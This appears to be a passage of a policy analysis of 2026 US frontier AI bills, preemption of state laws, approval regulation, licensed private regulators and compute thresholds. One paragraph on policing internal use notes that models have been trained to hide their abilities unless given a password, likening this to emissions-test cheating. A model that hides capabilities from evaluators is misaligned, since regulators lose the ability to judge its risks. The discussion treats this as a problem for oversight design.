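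In July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the one below it:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP publishes a transparency report by the day of release and reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, also publishes and follows a safety framework, registers with the Commerce Department, and pays for a yearly audit.
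- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, also retains a licensed verification organisation.

The audit checks whether the company kept to its framework. The verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the precautions are good enough. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This is a reasonable aim, but there is no agreed way to weigh better medical research against a small chance of an epidemic, so two competent assessors could easily disagree about the same model.

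A new under secretary of commerce would license the assessors and have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks. Those requirements could become a public standard, which the states lack. The under secretary could raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models become cheaper to train, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

The assessor reports at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe what steps it will take on any recommendations, and the assessor has seven days to judge whether those steps are enough. If a new capability undermines an earlier favourable report, the assessor must issue a supplement within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a major change to a model.

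The bill requires none of this before a release. A developer could release a model a week after a favourable report and, unless the assessor or the under secretary intervened, wait almost six months for the next one. Developers must explain how they assess their models, and outsiders judge the explanation, but no outsider has to test a particular model before its public release.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a cyber or biological weapon. These figures are nearly the same as those in Anthropic's leaked draft, and "imminent" raises the same difficulty. But under the bill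 the secretary makes the decision, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, whereas Anthropic's draft would have required the government to persuade a judge first.

The secretary would first issue a provisional order. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The secretary would have to justify the order and rule within 30 days of the request.

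A provisional order lapses 45 days after the secretary issues it or seven days after the hearing ruling, whichever comes first. If the secretary issues the order on 1 March and the developer waits until 11 March to ask for a hearing, the ruling is due by 10 April and the order lapses by 15 April. The secretary may then have only five days after the ruling to issue a final order. If the developer asks for a hearing on 2 March instead, the provisional order could lapse on 8 April. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

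If officials miss the deadline, the restriction therefore ends by default, and they can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. An understaffed department would find the deadline hard to meet, but it would have much less work than under a law that required it to review every new model, because it would act only in emergencies.

The bill is weaker on how the secretary would learn of an emergency. Large developers send a summary of risks from internal use every three months by default, and all developers report incidents. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to retain an assessor. A company with $4 billion in revenue would not have to, even though it could train an equally dangerous model, and the government might learn of the danger only after something had gone wrong.

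The bill also makes these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. It would force officials to state their reasons and defend them at a hearing. But an administration could still use the older powers again by giving a different reason, such as a serious but not yet imminent threat to national security.

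LegiScan lists US HB9925 as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House also referred the bill to the Science, Space and Technology Committee.

### Bills that put a government test before release

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would make testing compulsory and set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to submit systems that crossed a compute threshold before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported when the senators unveiled the bill.

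Under the bill, a developer must take part in the testing programme before it can lawfully sell or release a model. The model does not have to pass, so the developer could apparently release it even after an alarming result. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later oversight.

The bill also does not set the length of a review, and its effect depends on what counts as taking part. If handing over the model is enough, a developer could release it before the testers had finished. If the developer has to complete the programme, it faces a review with no deadline.

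Another Senate bill, which would create an AI Safety Board, provides for access to a model 45 days before release, compared with 30 days in the voluntary federal programme. Early access gives testers a predictable amount of time, but a developer has little reason to wait for their conclusions unless somebody can act on them.

The talks between Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, started from a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).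 A duty of care doesn't prescribe particular tests, but a company without test results would struggle to show that it had been careful.

The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block certain models, with a role for the federal courts. Stan described that role as a company's right to challenge a decision to block its model. If the company has to sue, the model stays off the market unless a judge steps in, whereas if the government has to get a court order first, the developer can release the model while the case is pending.

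The senators also disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts, while Cruz spoke of a focus on biological and nuclear threats. Everett and Gold reported that by late September Cruz was saying any markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the lame-duck period after the election. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

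Democrats have been preparing for the next Congress. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework for addressing "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day a House Democrat put forward a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On 19 November three House members from both parties published an outline for AI safety legislation, according to an announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

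| Law or bill | Scope | Review period before release | Main duty, and who tests or checks | Power to stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | None | Disclosure; developer follows its own framework | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | None | Disclosure; developer follows its own framework | None | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
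| Illinois SB 315 | Same | None | Disclosure, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | None | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; Commission can designate others | None | Testing by the developer; Commission can run its own | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Above 10^26 FLOP and $50 million revenue | None | Disclosure and licensed assessors; government testing voluntary | None | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
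| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers | None | Disclosure, audits and licensed assessors | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | In House committee |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Above a compute threshold | Test before release, no fixed length | Testing by the Energy Department | Only against developers that don't take part | Not passed; sponsors sought a vote in September |
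| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Most advanced models | Not settled | Duty of care; who tests is in dispute | Yes, with a role for the courts | Stalled in September |

### The bargain over state law

A federal AI bill has to settle what happens to the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The ban would have replaced the laws it stopped with almost nothing. Obernolte, who had supported the ban, has since proposed that the states give up their frontier safety laws in exchange for the federal government taking on the work.

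In return, the June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock thinks that courts would have read this broadly, judging a law by its effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, a state rule about chatbots might have been unenforceable if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model. Bullock expected the draft to displace a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many state laws on children's use of chatbots.

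The FRONTIER Act would narrow preemption of state law to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and set terms for their own use of AI. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the act would preempt.

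This is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had called a reasonable compromise. But the three-year limit is gone, so the override would last until Congress repealed it. The override would also stop states from requiring outside testing or certification before release, although the bill creates no such federal requirement.

The sponsors argue that companies need one set of rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promised a "uniform national standard" in place of a patchwork of state laws. This concern is serious for AI law as a whole but less persuasive for frontier safety, where Illinois and New York have largely followed California. A company that can report an incident within 72 hours satisfies all three states. The patchwork would become a real burden if the states diverged, for example by requiring different tests of the same model.

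Bullock makes a better case for federal control by arguing that states can't do the job well. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing complicated technical regulations, and it could set conditions for auditors that Illinois can't. Only the federal government could plausibly handle work that involves classified information about weapons. That expertise takes years to build, so Bullock wants Congress to start now, even if the first version is modest. Bullock acknowledges that the plan's weak point is that Commerce has to want the job, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

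Opponents object to federal rules that would stop states from setting stricter ones, though they don't usually deny that federal rules would be useful. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Congress to set a strong minimum and let states go further. They also asked for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, and for mandatory independent evaluation before a model is deployed internally or externally. By that measure, the FRONTIER Act gives up state authority and still doesn't require a test before release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group had already complained that the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

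The strongest objection to a federal override is that it could block future state laws and leave the country with rules designed for the models of 2026. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and Bullock expects them to pass tougher ones as the risks become harder to deny. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection by letting the under secretary update the requirements for safety frameworks every year. But it gives no official the power to require approval before a model is released, so adding that requirement would still take an act of Congress.

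The bill's override of state laws could also take effect before its own requirements do. The bill gives the override no separate start date, so it would presumably apply from the day of enactment. Large developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework, and very large ones would not need an assessor until a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for clients. Khan warned of the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint. A state could argue that the override doesn't cover SB 53, because the bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations and SB 53's are old, but the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise.

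Congress could fix the timing without renegotiating the whole deal by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. This would add little burden for the companies, since they already have to comply with California's law. Restoring an end date would be harder to agree on, because a permanent override is much of what its supporters stand to gain.

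## The theory of government approval and of licensed private regulators

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the laws on drugs and aircraft require a company to get permission before it sells a new product. Whether a similar system would work for frontier AI depends on how closely AI models resemble drugs or aircraft, and on how officials behave when they have no deadline.

### What drug approval depends on

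Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Because the company can't sell without approval, the regulator can insist on how the company runs the tests, and the company tests more than it otherwise would. Companies also have a reason to behave well, because their profits depend on future products, which a regulator that trusts them is likely to approve sooner.

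The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can run such a system because of conditions that took most of a century to develop. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets them yet.

A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but a developer or customer can retrain an AI model on new data, or connect it to software that helps it carry out long tasks, and either change can make it more dangerous than the version the regulator approved. The FDA can also pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same molecule, while an AI regulator may learn little about the next version of a model from an incident with an earlier one.

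Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI, or reliable probabilities for them. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but they didn't test for a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell consider this difference between drugs and AI perhaps the most important obstacle. It is less serious for cyberattacks than for loss of control.

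The regulator also has to see what companies are doing. A company can hardly run a clinical trial in secret, because trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and official registration, but an AI developer can test a model on its own computers and keep a bad result to itself. Close supervision of an industry takes many people. For example, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

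Finally, the regulator has to catch companies that skip approval. Health insurers help to enforce drug law, because they generally won't pay for an unapproved product. The nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of computing power, since frontier training needs a large data centre that is hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could keep companies that refuse oversight from accumulating advanced chips. This would work less well if training became cheap, and a national law can't reach a developer in a country with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international minimum standards matter more for AI than for drugs. They also point out that differences between countries need not lead to a race to the bottom, since European drug regulation was once weaker than American regulation and moved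 towards the stricter standard.

### Danger before release, and approval in stages

A trained AI model can do harm before its developer sells it, whereas a drug that fails its trials can usually be stored safely. Thieves might copy the model's weights, the model might break out of a test, or the company might use it to build a more capable successor. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, for some later modifications, or for the data centres where companies train and store models. Belfield would begin with a risk assessment before each frontier training run. This could in time become pre-approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

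Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed reply to the claim that approval doesn't fit AI. It adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new aircraft designs, and divides the work of an imagined federal AI agency into five stages:

1. While planning a model, the developer reports how much computation it intends to use. The remaining stages apply above 10^26 FLOP.
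2. Before training, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centre, and predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training.
3. During training, the agency compares the model's measured abilities with the predictions, and can pause the work if the model is far ahead of them. Meanwhile the agency and the developer agree on a list of requirements for the finished model and a test for each one.
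4. After training, the developer runs the tests. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of them. A board then decides whether to approve the model and on what conditions.
5. After release, the agency inspects the company, collects incident reports and has the model retested. It can suspend or revoke its approval.

This deals well with the problem of timing. The agency gets involved before there is a model to steal, and much of the planning happens during the months of training, so it adds less delay at the end. The developer also has a reason to predict accurately, because overestimating means paying for security it doesn't need and underestimating risks a pause. But Salvador assumed that a developer releases a new generation every one to two years. Companies now release models much more often, so the agency would have many more applications to handle at once.

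Staged approval does less to solve the problems of measurement and secrecy. Salvador rates 13 possible difficulties and calls five of them "deep": secret deployment, writing a complete list of requirements, finding tests that prove a model meets them, a compute threshold that goes out of date, and delay that could make the United States lose its lead. The first three resemble Carpenter and Ezell's objections.

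Internal use is especially hard to police. A company could copy a newly trained model and give it to its engineers the same day. It could also show the agency a doctored model. Researchers have trained models to hide their abilities unless the user enters a password. Salvador compares this to Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned the truth in 2015 from an employee who defied instructions from supervisors. Salvador therefore wants legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers in AI companies. These measures are sensible, but a rule about internal use would still depend heavily on employees being willing to report violations.

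Carpenter and Ezell would rather start with lighter rules and learn from them, as drug regulators did. From 1906, the US government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but it did not review new ones before sale until 1938. They acknowledge that a severe enough AI disaster might leave no good chance to apply the lesson.

### How long a review is worth

Even a good test makes people wait for a useful product. A simple calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real model.

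Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause $50 billion of harm if released. Testing has a 60% chance of catching the danger and preventing the harm. The expected benefit of testing is then:

0.01 × 0.60 × $50 billion = $300 million

Suppose also that each day of delay costs the public $5 million in benefits that existing models don't provide. Dividing $300 million by $5 million gives 60 days, the longest review whose benefits cover the cost of delay. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

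| Change | Expected harm prevented | Break-even review |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | 60 days |
| Chance of danger is 0.1% | $30 million | 6 days |
| Chance of danger is 5% | $1.5 billion | 300 days |
| Testing catches 30% | $150 million | 30 days |
| Testing catches 90% | $450 million | 90 days |
| Harm is $5 billion | $30 million | 6 days |
| Harm is $1 trillion | $6 billion | 1,200 days |
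| Delay costs $1 million a day | $300 million | 300 days |
| Delay costs $50 million a day | $300 million | 6 days |

Even a perfect test would justify a review of only 100 days. The chance of danger and the size of the harm affect the result much more, and Carpenter and Ezell say nobody can estimate either well. Congress therefore can't use the calculation to decide whether 30 days is better than 60, but it can use it to see what someone would have to believe to favour a very short or very long review.

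A review shorter than 60 days would be worth more in this example, because early tests usually find the most. Suppose testers would catch 30% of dangerous models in 10 days, 42% in 20 days, 48% in 30 days and 60% in 60 days. After subtracting the cost of delay, the review is worth $100 million at 10 days, $110 million at 20, $90 million at 30 and nothing at 60. Each percentage point is worth $5 million here and each day of delay costs $5 million, so the testers should continue only while another day raises their chance of catching a dangerous model by at least one percentage point.

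Some dangers take longer to find. If a second month let testers finish an uplift study, and this raised the catch rate to 90%, a 60-day review would be worth $150 million, more than any of the shorter reviews. This favours a short standard review, with an extension when testers can name the unfinished test and explain what it might reveal.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms and competing models. If testers wrongly flagged 5% of safe models and took another 60 days to clear each one, the expected cost would be about $15 million, or three days of benefits. Competition could matter more, because if a rival's model would cause half the same harm anyway, the break-even review time would fall to 30 days. This is a reason to apply the same rule to every leading developer.

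### Why officials may wait too long or approve too easily

Officials have more reason to fear approving a dangerous model than delaying a harmless one. If they approve a model and somebody uses it in an attack, the victims and the officials responsible are easy to identify. If they hold back a harmless model, a patient who would have been diagnosed earlier with its help will probably never find out. Officials without a deadline therefore have a reason to ask for one more test. In the example above, officials who gave lost benefits only a tenth of their proper weight would consider a review of up to 600 days worthwhile.

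The history of drug law suggests that visible harm can shape a regulator. More than 100 people died in 1937 after a company sold a medicine that contained a toxic chemical, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Congress strengthened the law in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects. A useful drug that arrives two years late rarely produces a comparable scandal. Congress limited the delay by giving the FDA 60 days to reject a drug under the 1938 law and 180 days from 1962 onward. But statistical studies of drug reviews have found that deadlines can cause rushed decisions.

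This pressure towards delay is probably weaker for AI. The losers from a slow review would include a few very rich companies that know what each day of delay costs them, and these companies could push officials to approve models too easily. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) lists several ways an industry can capture its regulator: bribery, campaign money and lobbying, shared professional circles, and the regulator's need for information that only the companies have. Funding may be another. Company fees paid for slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. Politicians may also press officials to approve a model quickly so that the country stays ahead of China. Officials who gave the possible harm a tenth of its proper weight would stop testing after six days.

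An agency can have both of these biases at once without one cancelling out the other, which allows the favouritism between companies that the Center for American Progress warned about. An open-ended review makes favouritism easier, since officials who keep asking questions never have to issue a refusal that a court could examine. A deadline limits delay but doesn't prevent excessive leniency. A public standard and published reasons would make favouritism easier to spot.

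### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that private organisations do most of the regulating. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which their system would regulate. They set out an early version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They think that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry standards bodies would let people who don't answer to voters make political decisions.

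Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government decides what regulation should achieve and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each AI company must hire one and can switch to another. The private regulators write rules, monitor their clients and penalise violations. They compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because the government holds all of them to the same outcomes and can take away their licences. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will attract investors and engineers to build better testing tools, which they doubt a government agency would do.

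They give the example of biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract for adversarial testing with a licensed company. A group of experts would license companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. The group would reassess the companies often and turn this general principle into more specific measures as knowledge improved.

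*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that competing private bodies write standards, evaluate models and audit developers. The competition is meant partly to discover new ways of regulating with AI, which could let a small team do far more checking than it can today.

Frontier AI may have too few companies to support a market of licensed private regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could not support several competing regulators, and Khan counted only about five at the frontier. A private regulator with two clients could lose half its income if it annoyed one of them. Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government would find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, but this advantage disappears if there are only five developers.

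Private regulators are also harder to oversee when the harm is a rare catastrophe. For self-driving cars, the government can count accidents to see which private regulator's clients have too many, but it can't wait for engineered epidemics to happen before judging a regulator. In the biological example, the experts therefore have to judge a tester's methods, which requires much of the technical knowledge that governments are assumed to lack. Hadfield and Clark concede that the government would still need more experts of its own.

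A private regulator might also help its clients cheat. Hadfield and Clark expect competitors to expose this, but they admit the system fails if the government doesn't pay for proper oversight, as happened with credit-rating agencies before 2008 and Boeing's 737 MAX. The opposite risk is that politicians respond to an accident by dictating the details themselves. Companies that expect this have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator.

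Regulatory markets therefore look better suited to common uses of AI, such as hiring or driving, which involve many companies and produce frequent results to measure. For frontier models, licensed testers could add staff and new methods to a government programme, but they would be a poor replacement for it.

### Constitutional limits on licensing models

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a US licensing system would need an act of Congress because, under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. An agency that tried to license all frontier models under an old statute would be easy to challenge in court.

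The harder question is whether a model counts as speech under the First Amendment. The leading example is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle, which the government treated as a defence article that required an export licence. A federal district court agreed with the program's author that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not extend this protection to object code, the form of a program that a machine reads. The case is not binding precedent, and the law on software remains unsettled.

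Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. This seems reasonable, since researchers can use algorithms to explain ideas to each other, while billions of weights mean almost nothing to a human reader. They think the amendment also protects text that people produce with a model, but gives the model itself no speech rights. Even if a court treated a model's release as speech, they expect approval regulation to survive as an administrative restraint with proper procedures. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

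In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must either license a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and that the court must then rule promptly. If judges applied this rule to AI models, an open-ended review would probably be unconstitutional. A 30-day review would have a better chance, especially if the government had to go to court to extend the ban. Congress could reduce the legal risk by including these protections from the start, even if it believes weights are not speech.

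Due process is a smaller concern for Mark and Scher, but they advise regulators to say clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If the law promises approval to any model that meets published requirements, a developer whose model meets them has a strong claim to a hearing before officials refuse, so a clear public standard would limit officials as well as companies. The claim is weaker if the law leaves approval to the agency's judgment. The Constitution also restricts how far Congress can give public power to private bodies, so a public agency would need to supervise private regulators and be able to overrule their decisions.

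Mark and Scher expect slow rulemaking to be the largest legal obstacle to approval regulation. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to them, and by then the models may have changed. Congress could write the main duties into law and let the agency update individual tests more quickly. Congress would still have to define the agency's power carefully, because a vague instruction to keep AI safe would give companies more grounds to challenge each new test.

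## Studies of compute and spending thresholds

To define an agency's power over frontier models, Congress has to say which models count. Most laws and bills so far use training compute, mainly because a developer can estimate it before training. As Belfield points out, people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

### Estimating a training run

For language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

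training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

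6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Its developer would have to use about 24 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold.

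Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those go into the formula. V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter model.

Hardware records provide a second estimate. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second does 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips a week. In practice it would take more, because chips rarely run at top speed. A cloud company can check how many chips were used and for how long without seeing the model's design or data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service,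 discusses comparing the two estimates to verify what a developer declares.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) make a detailed case for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring more risk. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society would cope with an attack, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

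Heim and Koessler defend a compute threshold as a filter that picks out models for a closer look. Compute is easy to calculate and fairly hard to cheat on, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods ends up with a weaker model. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower a model's benchmark score without making the model much less capable. A compute threshold also spares companies too small to pay for that much compute. They estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips would cost about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, not counting staff or earlier experiments. They compare the filter to US ecological risk assessments, which start by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and go further only if it does.

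On this view, a cruder measure should trigger lighter duties. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold might have to notify the government and test the model, but the safeguards required should depend on the test results. A testing law fits this approach well, but a compulsory 60-day wait is a much heavier duty than a notice, so it needs a more precise threshold.

### Hooker's case against

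Hooker (2024) concluded in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds then in use were "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker headed a research group at the AI developer Cohere, which based a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, partly on the essay.

Hooker's main evidence came from a public leaderboard that ranks open-weight models by test scores. Over two years, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker attributes such results to better data and training methods.

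The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a model's size isn't the same as its training compute. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion. The formula above gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, so the smaller model scored higher with about a fifth of the compute. A gap that large could still leave the better of two models below a threshold that the worse one exceeds. But both models were far below 10^25 FLOP, and the leaderboard measured general ability, so the result is weak evidence about the models that a testing law is meant to cover.

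Hooker also objected that no government had justified its choice of number, and that the laws defined FLOP too loosely to prevent evasion. No released model had reached 10^26 FLOP at the time. Hooker worried that governments would assign their few AI experts to hypothetical future models while existing ones caused harm. Hooker recommended a threshold that moves automatically with the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures.

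Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed how the laws use compute, since crossing a threshold mostly leads to reporting and evaluation. All three researchers want governments to update their thresholds and to use other measures too. They disagree more about whether a crude filter like compute is worth having in the meantime. Heim and Koessler have the better argument when a law has to apply before anyone has tested the model, because Hooker's index would need test results.

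### How many models are above each threshold

xAI's Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch estimated to be above 10^26, in February 2025. By the middle of that year Epoch had listed 33 models above 10^25, from 12 developers. Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. The May 2026 estimates that CSIS cites come to only about 18, three of them above 10^26.

The later total is smaller, but a model's training compute can't fall after training, so the two counts must use different rules, perhaps about uncertain cases or models no longer in use. Companies often keep their compute figures secret. Epoch called ten of its 33 estimates speculative and named another 22 models that might have belonged on the list. When it had to infer compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A government that could demand the figures would have a far more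 accurate count. The number of models above 10^26 is probably higher now because developers have released more since May.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then assumed that compute would be distributed across the other models much as it had been since 2010, and adjusted for how many models were close to the largest in compute.

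| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms | About 80 | 528 |

The three models known in May 2026 are closest to the lowest scenario, although secrecy may explain part of the shortfall. If past trends continued, developers would train almost 70 such models a year between 2027 and 2030, or more than one a week. An office that gave each a 30-day review would have five or six reviews under way at any time, not counting updates to older models.

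Raising the threshold could limit the workload. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A relative threshold could do this automatically, for example by covering any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest one. In Epoch's middle scenario, only 11 models would be above that threshold in 2030. In mid-2025, Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's list were above that, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were just below it. The drawback of a relative threshold is that a company could escape testing because a rival had trained a larger model, even though its own model was no safer.

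Whether to raise the threshold depends on what the tests are for. Unfamiliar abilities usually appear first in the most advanced models, so testers looking for new dangers should concentrate on those. But if the aim is to keep a known ability away from criminals, such as substantial help with making a pathogen, testing the tenth company to reach it matters as much as testing the first. The threshold should then fall as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, which suits only the search for new dangers.

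### Getting more from less compute

If training a model with a given ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and better methods halve the compute needed every year, it would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. A few months later, a developer could train a model with that ability without reaching even the EU's threshold.

Epoch's check on its own estimates found two efficient open-weight models that were below the EU's compute threshold but performed as if they were above it. Epoch took models with known training compute and estimated that compute from their test scores. Llama-3 70B was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch's estimate was 2 × 10^25. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25.

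A developer can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to get comparable capabilities while staying under a threshold. A law that ignores the larger model would let a company keep that model in-house and release a smaller, nearly as capable one without testing it. But if the law counts all of the larger model's training, it could cover every small model that learned from a large one.

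Reasoning at run time is harder to account for in a training threshold. Models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before they answer, and a user can also have a model make many attempts and keep the best, but neither adds to the compute used in training. For this reason, Epoch did not try to infer o1's training compute from its scores. Run-time reasoning also complicates testing, because an attacker with enough money could give the model more time to think than the testers did.

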